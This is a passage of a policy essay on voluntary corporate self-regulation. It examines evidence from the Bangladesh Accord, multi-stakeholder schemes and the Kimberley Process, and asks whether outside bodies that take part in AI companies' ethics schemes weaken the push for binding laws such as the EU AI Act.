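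The arbitration cases concerned only two brands, while the inspections covered most of the country's big exporters. By January 2018 the Accord's inspectors had found more than 118,500 hazards at over 1,800 factories, and the factories had fixed 83 per cent of those found in the first round of inspections. Two years later the repair rate was 91 per cent, according to *Accord factories complete only 2pc remediation works in 1 year* (2020). By then the Accord had cut off 167 factories for making too little progress.

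These percentages make the factories look safer than they were. Only 273 of them had finished all their initial repairs by January 2020, and 1,101 were behind schedule. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* reports that in October 2017, after four years of work, fewer than a third had a complete and tested fire alarm system. A factory could report good progress by repairing its wiring and replacing its doors while it still had no working alarm. Averages in AI scorecards can hide an important failure in the same way.

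The Accord's scope was also narrow. It covered safety but not wages, and at first its inspectors did not examine boilers. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory they had inspected, and killed at least ten people. The inspections now include boilers.

Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government resented that the Accord, a foreign body, could cut off a factory's orders, and the dispute reached the country's highest court. International Accord's *RSC* records that on 1 June 2020 a new Bangladeshi organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the Accord's local staff and inspections. Factory owners share control of the council with brands and unions. The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster* says that the change followed a ruling by the highest court, and The Daily Star has also reported that the council cannot legally force brands to stop buying from factories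 that fail to make progress. The brands have signed a successor agreement, the International Accord, but the factory inspectors no longer have the power to make them stop buying from those factories.

By 30 June 2026, factories had corrected 81 per cent of 156,325 hazards at 1,773 sites, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's latest *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). This does not prove that standards have slipped since 2020, because inspectors keep finding new hazards and the council changed its method of calculation in January 2026. But The Financial Express's *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* reported, more than ten years after the collapse, that only 665 of about 1,800 factories had fixed every hazard from their first inspection.

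Progress was slower where the government was in charge. The Daily Star cites research by the Centre for Policy Dialogue, a think tank in Dhaka, which found that factories in the government-led programme had completed 54 per cent of their repairs on average. The Accord's factories supplied large foreign brands and probably had more money for repairs, so this comparison has the same selection problem as those between chemical companies. Stronger evidence that enforcement helped comes from within the Accord, where suppliers that had missed their deadlines for years began to catch up after the unions took their customer to arbitration.

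### MSI Integrity's review of 40 schemes

Most voluntary schemes that involve outsiders are much weaker than the Accord. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 such schemes, not including the Accord. All were international "multi-stakeholder initiatives", in which companies and other groups, such as charities or governments, jointly set standards for members to follow. They included the Forest Stewardship Council, Fairtrade International, the body behind SA8000, and the Global Network Initiative, which covers how technology companies respond when governments demand censorship or users' data.

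MSI Integrity began in 2010 as a project at Harvard Law School. Over ten years its researchers read more than 1,500 pages of the schemes' rules, interviewed hundreds of people and observed meetings. They concluded that the "grand experiment has failed". In their view the schemes are useful for learning and building trust, but do not hold companies accountable, protect people from abuse or give victims a remedy.

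Their evidence is mostly about how the schemes work:

- Only 13 per cent had members of the affected groups, such as farm workers, on their governing bodies.
- Most did not require any unannounced audits.
- Almost a third had no complaints procedure. Of the 27 that did, seven published the outcomes of particular complaints.
- Eighteen could discipline members, and 11 of those published a list of members they had suspended or expelled.
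- Only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect in the previous five years.

The standards were also often vague. MSI Integrity examined eight prominent supply-chain schemes and found that more than half mentioned or encouraged a living or fair wage, but only one required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date.

The review has important limits, some of which MSI Integrity acknowledges. MSI Integrity relied heavily on public documents and lacked the resources to study what each scheme had achieved in practice. The review can therefore show that a scheme lacks a complaints procedure, but not whether workers at member companies are better off than workers elsewhere. Unlike the chemical studies, it had no comparison group. It also drew general conclusions about schemes as different as a coffee label and a code for private security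 firms. MSI Integrity had a larger argument to make as well, since it ended the review by calling for workers and communities to own and run companies.

Bennett Freeman, who helped to found or govern four of the schemes, called the verdict premature in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*. He wrote that the founders meant the schemes to supplement governments, not replace them, and that it is very hard to prove that a scheme has prevented an abuse. He conceded that all four had serious flaws. For instance, the Fair Labor Association, which monitors working conditions, had no trade unions on its board.

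A label tells shoppers that somebody has checked, so the scheme behind it ought to be able to show that the checks work, even though Freeman is right that missing evidence does not prove failure. He and MSI Integrity both want more law alongside the schemes, and disagree mainly about whether the schemes can hold a company to account. Freeman argued that the four he knows have mechanisms that "compel" companies to show what they have done. MSI Integrity would reply that this lasts only while the company wants to stay, because a member that does not want to deal with an abuse can leave. By contrast, a brand that signed the Accord in 2013 committed itself for five years.

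## Does taking part legitimise self-regulation?

A voluntary scheme that achieves little can still do harm if it persuades people that they don't need a law. MSI Integrity and Bennett Freeman both wanted law alongside such schemes. Some critics go further and think the schemes make law less likely, and that every church or campaign group that joins one adds to this effect. If so, an outside body could win several concessions from a company and still leave the public worse protected than if it had stayed away.

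### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. When an outside body takes part in a company's voluntary scheme, people trust the scheme more.
2. People who trust the scheme press less hard for a law.
3. With less pressure, a law becomes less likely or weaker.
4. The law would have protected people better than the scheme does, even after any improvements the outside body obtains.

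Taking part in a voluntary scheme leaves people worse protected if it calms public concern and so prevents a law that would have protected them better. Each of these premises is an empirical claim that could be false. A scheme nobody has heard of won't reassure anyone, and a scheme can't prevent a law that the legislature was never going to pass.

Taking part could do damage in four ways, which critics often conflate. The most familiar is that a company borrows the reputation of those who take part, which is the concern behind the charge of "pope washing" against Anthropic. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, says ethics washing happens when ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Companies can't easily produce that asset themselves. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 American adults,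 found that only 9 per cent thought the rules AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public. A church or a rights group has credibility that the companies lack, so a company has good reason to want its participation.

Public demand for law can also weaken without any outside body taking part, so this is a separate mechanism. A company's promise alone may make voters or officials think somebody is dealing with the problem.

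Companies can also frame the problem in their own terms. In *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, complains that OpenAI always qualifies its calls for regulation. It asks for rules on artificial general intelligence, or on models above some threshold, which leaves out the products it already sells. An outside body that accepts such an agenda can spend years giving sound advice that doesn't address those products.

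The fourth mechanism is dependence on a company's money or access. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused technology companies of paying for academic work on ethics to create an illusion of action. Companies can do this without censoring anyone. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, academics critical of the big technology companies are less likely to apply for the posts those companies fund.

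The remedies also differ. A campaign group that refuses a company's money avoids financial dependence, but it still lends the company its name. A group that takes part while publicly demanding a law partly addresses premise 2, as the American bishops did when they met technology firms and lobbied Congress on the same day. Neither step helps much if the company still sets the agenda.

### What an endorsement is worth

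A company can have a purely financial reason to want an outside body's support for a voluntary scheme. Suppose, hypothetically, that a law would cost the company 100 and has a 60 per cent chance of passing, so its expected cost is 60. A voluntary scheme with the outside body's support costs 20 and cuts the law's chance of passing to 30 per cent. The company's total expected cost is then 50, made up of 20 for the scheme and 30 for the law. It would therefore adopt the scheme even if it did not care about the people the law would protect.

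Suppose a respected church endorses the scheme, and the chance of the law passing falls to 20 per cent. The company's expected cost drops from 50 to 40, so the endorsement is worth 10 to it, half of what it spends on the scheme.

Suppose that the law is worth 150 to the public and the scheme is worth 30, and that the scheme adds nothing once the law is in force.

| | Chance of a law | Expected cost to the company | Expected benefit to the public |
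|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 60% | 60 | 90 |
| Scheme | 30% | 50 | 66 |
| Endorsed scheme | 20% | 40 | 54 |

In this example, the church's endorsement leaves the public 12 worse off. To undo that, the church would have to get the company to improve the scheme until it was worth 45 instead of 30. The church has some bargaining power, since the company would spend up to 10 more on the scheme to keep the endorsement. But spending 10 more may not raise the scheme's worth by 15. Even if it did, the public would only be as well off as it was with the unendorsed scheme. For the public to do as well as it would with only the prospect of the law, the endorsed scheme would have to be worth 75.

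The result is different when a law is unlikely. If a law has only a 10 per cent chance of passing, the public's expected benefit without a scheme is 15. A scheme worth 30 would be an improvement even if it removed any chance of a law. But the company would have no reason to spend 20 to avoid an expected cost of 10. If it invites outsiders in anyway, it probably has other motives, such as attracting staff or avoiding a boycott.

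An outside body risks the most by letting a company use its name when a bill is close to passing, which is also when the company has the most reason to ask.

### When pre-emption leaves people better off

A voluntary scheme can pre-empt regulation, making a binding law less likely or weaker, but this may not be a loss for the public. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) treated a campaign for regulation like a rival firm trying to enter a market. Campaigning takes time and money, because people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. An established firm normally keeps rivals out by making entry less rewarding, for instance by building enough capacity to win a price war. Polluters in the model deter campaigns in a way that does more good, by cleaning up voluntarily until a law would add too little to justify campaigning for it.

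Suppose a strict law is worth 50 to the public, and a campaign costing 20 would be certain to get it passed. The public would gain 30. If the polluters first do a clean-up worth 35 to the public, the law would add only 15, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public then has no reason to campaign and gains 35 instead of 30, while the polluters spend less than the law would have required.

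People can always choose to campaign for regulation, so firms that want to prevent a campaign have to leave them at least as well off as a successful one would. This requires a real threat of regulation. Maxwell and colleagues measured that threat by growth in the membership of conservation groups, and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their toxic releases. By contrast, chemical companies that merely joined their industry's code did not clean up faster than those that didn't join.

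The good outcome depends on conditions that AI promises often fail to meet, including that people can tell what a promise is worth. Suppose the clean-up in the example appears to be worth 35 but delivers only 10. People still stay at home, and they end up with 10 instead of 30. An outside body that takes part may cause this mistake if it endorses a promise it can't check, but it makes the mistake less likely if it inspects the company and publishes what it finds.

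The improvement also has to last. A factory that has installed a filter will probably go on using it, but a developer can revise its safety framework after the campaign ends, and the four leading developers have all softened their pledges to pause. The people who are spared the work and expense of campaigning should also be the people at risk. That is doubtful when a few American groups decide whether to press a company whose models people use all over the world.

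*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a study of how voluntary schemes affect support for regulation, says the schemes' benefits depend on firms making a genuine effort and may still be smaller than those of a law.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, presents a model of self-regulation with boycotts and a regulator. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but delays improvements, because each side has a reason to wait and see what the other does. When no regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activists benefit from being able to pressure them. That fits the case of Nestlé, which sold infant formula in many countries that had no laws on marketing it. When a regulator is active, a firm can use the same voluntary steps to avoid regulation, and the advantage shifts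 towards the firm. A campaign group in Brussels or Sacramento therefore has more reason to be suspicious of an invitation to take part than a group in a country where no official is considering a law.

### Whether promises reduce support for law

These models assume that voluntary action reduces the demand for law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with experiments on three American groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less keen on much stricter government rules. The effect on activists and officials is striking, since they ought to be harder to satisfy than the average voter.

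The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. This is awkward for outside bodies, which often count persuading the last few companies to sign as a success. A church that persuades a reluctant developer to join a voluntary declaration may help make a law seem unnecessary. The effect also helps explain why George Shultz urged American companies in South Africa that had not yet signed the Sullivan Principles to do so while a bill was before Congress.

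Dennis Kolcava, Lukas Rudolph and Thomas Bernauer found a similar effect in Switzerland, which they report in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021). The setting was a national referendum on how Swiss companies behave in other countries. Through the Responsible Business Initiative, citizens and civil society groups tried to change the constitution so that the UN's principles on business and human rights would bind Swiss firms (Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer, *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision*, 2022).

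Many Swiss churches campaigned for the initiative, and some hung banners from their buildings. In November 2020 it won 50.7 per cent of the popular vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. A small drop in support could have lost it the popular vote too. A milder law took effect instead, requiring companies to report on their conduct and to check their supply chains for child labour and conflict minerals. Because the churches were campaigning for a law, companies could not use the churches' reputation to improve their own.

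Experiments like these record only what people answer soon after reading about a voluntary programme. In a real campaign, opponents would reply that the programme was weak, and some of the effect might wear off. The headline results also don't establish what an outside body adds, and they support premise 2 much better than premise 1.

The closest study of AI tests neither premise. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed respondents pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers didn't tell any respondents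 that companies had already made promises, so the study can't show whether promises weaken support for law.

There seems to be some public support for government regulation that voluntary schemes could weaken. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Their preference for government over company control was only about a quarter as large. For AI in the workplace, they had no clear preference between the two, and Brazilians slightly preferred company control. Many people seem to care more about whether rules aim at safety than about who makes them. If so, a voluntary scheme that looks serious about safety could satisfy a fair number of them, and a respected endorser could help it look serious.

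American polls show firmer support for compulsory rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 1,007 likely voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22. They were choosing in the abstract, which is easier than choosing between a bill that may fail and a promise companies say they are already keeping.

The same survey has a result that resembles pre-emption. According to the AI Policy Institute, 57 per cent of respondents wanted to ban a data centre from their area when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but 38 per cent did when the alternative came with safeguards. Those safeguards were mandatory, so the result shows only that a milder law can reduce support for a stricter one. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and has an interest in showing that voters want mandatory safeguards.

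The missing experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could describe a proposed AI law to everyone, tell a random half that the companies had already promised much the same thing, and tell some of that half that a church or rights group had endorsed the promise. In another version, the endorser could add that the law was still necessary. If that removed the effect, outside bodies could take part with much less worry.

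Public opinion may also matter less than the argument assumes. The AI Policy Institute's poll found large majorities for binding rules while the debate over federal rules was still unresolved. If a legislature ignores two-thirds of voters, a promise that lowers support for binding rules to 60 per cent probably changes little. Lobbying and campaign money may be the greater obstacle, and a church wouldn't remove them by refusing to attend a meeting.

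### Ethics washing in Brussels

The best-known complaint about ethics washing in AI came from Metzinger, one of the 52 experts the European Commission appointed in 2018 to write ethics guidelines for AI. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count 26 members from companies and their lobby groups, half the total. Only four members were experts in ethics, and ten organisations worked on consumer protection or civil rights.

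The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online clothes retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The two held workshops and produced a list. Industry members then pushed to remove the term. The final text, published in April 2019, refers instead to tensions and trade-offs, and contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, had already told the European Parliament that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated".

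Metzinger uses "ethics washing" to mean that companies conduct an ethical debate in order to postpone or prevent laws. Klöver and Fanta report one fact that supports him. The same group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but it paused those discussions in November 2018 because it feared that the ethics guidelines would be late. This is a rare identifiable case of work on ethics delaying talks about law, though the delay lasted only months and may have been innocent.

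In an article excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject. He did not conclude that he should have stayed out of the group. His membership lent the document some credibility, but it also let him later explain in detail how industry had weakened it. An outsider could have criticised the final wording but would not have known what the group had taken out.

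Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, blamed governments as well as companies. He argued that politicians who can't or won't pass a law find ethics an attractive substitute because it lets them appear to act. He called it the "easy" or "soft" option, in a passage quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). He also described "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever principles restrict it least. One of his examples was a member of DeepMind's ethics team who kept telling a conference how ethically the company behaved while blaming the British government for the transfer of 1.6 million patient records. DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* repeats this example.

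Wagner still thought that companies could do ethics properly. He wanted them to involve outsiders early, accept independent oversight, publish reasons for their decisions and keep a stable list of standards. They should also state how their commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict. Most of these would be good conditions for joining a scheme, and Google's short-lived council of 2019 would have failed them.

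In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) agreed that companies use ethical language to fend off regulation. But she argued that some critics had overreacted by treating ethics itself as a sham or as the opposite of law and politics, a mistake she called ethics bashing. Anyone who calls a powerless ethics board a fraud on the public has made a moral judgement, and needs moral reasoning to defend it.

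In the longer version of her article, published in the collection *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Bietti used moral argument to conclude that corporate ethics efforts are mostly wrong. She thought an ethics board should be judged by whether its decisions can restrain what the company does for profit, not only by whether its members are diverse.

She also claimed that the more people pursue ethical inquiry for outside ends such as reputation, the less moral value it has for society. That seems too strong. DeepMind may have appointed its review panel partly to help its reputation, but the panel's security firm still found eleven real vulnerabilities. Knowing a company's motive can help an outside body decide what to watch for, but not judge whether its work will be useful.

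Ethics bashing would also be a damaging mistake for churches and campaign groups. They can only ask for a law because they think something is wrong, often before any statute forbids it. If critics persuade people that all moral talk about technology is public relations, they weaken the campaign for law as well as the companies' ethical claims.

### Leaving

An outside body can leave a scheme if it believes it is legitimising weak self-regulation. Leaving certainly ends the dependence and should also withdraw the reputation the body lent to the scheme, but two departures by campaign groups suggest that it often achieves less.

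Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with academics and civil society groups. The digital rights group Access Now resigned from it in October 2020. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also said that groups like itself had a shrinking role in the Partnership. By then Access Now favoured a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership was unlikely to adopt that position because its founders included companies that sold the technology.

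The Partnership continued after Access Now left. It had about a hundred members, so one departure made little difference to its image, and no company visibly changed its conduct in response. Access Now put its effort into a coalition demanding legal bans, which it might have done even if it had stayed. Leaving did make its position easier to understand, since it no longer had to explain why it belonged to the same organisation as the companies it wanted to restrain.

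Global Witness had far more standing in the scheme it left. Its investigations in the 1990s showed how diamonds paid for civil war in Angola, and it helped to create the Kimberley Process, under which governments have certified rough diamonds as conflict-free since 2003. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that rebel movements sell to fund wars against governments, which leaves out violence by governments. In 2008 Zimbabwean soldiers killed about 200 people in the Marange diamond fields, and in November 2011 the Kimberley Process agreed to allow exports from Marange.

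Global Witness left the scheme the following month. Charmian Gooch, one of the group's founders, said that most buyers still couldn't know whether their diamonds had funded violence, and that the scheme had become an accomplice to diamond laundering. The group also cited the scheme's failures over Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela.

The departure got wide coverage, but the governments did not widen the definition over the next decade. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change, and a government that sells the diamonds in question is unlikely to be embarrassed by a resignation in London. Other campaign groups stayed, so the governments could still claim that the scheme included civil society. Another early champion of the scheme, the Canadian group now named IMPACT, left in 2017 for similar reasons.

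The Kimberley Process also differs from the AI schemes because its members are states with laws behind their certificates. Global Witness therefore couldn't accuse it of pre-empting law, and complained instead that the certificate reassured shoppers who had good reason to worry. This is the borrowed-reputation mechanism without the pre-emption of law.

Axon, by contrast, paused its drone after most of its ethics board resigned together. Resignations seem to work when most of the outsiders leave at once, while the company needs them. They seem to do much less when others stay or when the scheme can continue without the person who leaves. Companies went on using Sullivan's code, for example, after he left.

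Threatening to leave had more effect in Brussels, though not the effect Metzinger wanted. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics threatened to withdraw from the expert group if the guidelines kept a section on the long-term risks of AI. The group cut the section to a footnote. The Commission wanted a text that all the experts could sign, so two of the 52 had considerable influence by threatening to leave before publication. Metzinger and the consumer groups could in principle have used the same threat to keep the red lines.

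### Promises as first drafts of laws

Defenders of voluntary schemes sometimes reply that promises make laws easier to pass, because the promises supply the wording and show that companies can comply with it.

Europe's 2019 guidelines are a fair test because critics feared they would displace legislation. The legislation did arrive, although slowly. The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020, and two of the group's ethicists, Mark Coeckelbergh and Metzinger, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act refers to the guidelines, and several of their headings, such as human oversight and technical robustness, reappear in it as legal requirements for high-risk systems.

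Some of the red lines came back as well:

| Red line that the expert group dropped | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Bans social scoring |
| Identifying people by automated face recognition | Bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI systems that operate in disguise | Makes companies tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious |
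| Research on autonomous weapons | Leaves military AI out altogether |

Industry could get the red lines removed from an advisory document because it held half the seats, but it had none in the European Parliament, where campaign groups such as Access Now pressed for bans. So the voluntary guidelines didn't stop the law, and may have given it some of its vocabulary, but the law's firmest parts were ones the guidelines had left out. The bans took effect in February 2025, nearly six years after the guidelines. No one can say how much sooner they would have come if the Commission had started with a law.

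California offers evidence for both sides. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, argued that it would mostly require companies to do what they had already promised. This was a good argument that he could not have made without the voluntary commitments. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. A milder bill, SB 53, became law a year later.

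A supporter of voluntary promises can argue that the companies' own texts became the model for a statute. A critic can answer that the statute left the companies in charge of the content because their promises had led legislators to see safety as a document that each developer writes for itself. Both arguments are plausible, and the second describes a clear case of framing. The companies' opposition also counts against the idea that a firm that makes a promise will accept a law requiring the same thing. The signatories of the Sullivan Principles had likewise fought the attempt to make their code compulsory.

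A company's promise can be useful to its employees before any legislature takes it up. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026), a paper on AI's environmental effects, suggests that even a commitment made for marketing could give employees leverage over their employer. An outside body can increase that leverage by insisting on wording that an employee could quote in a meeting and a legislator could copy into a bill.
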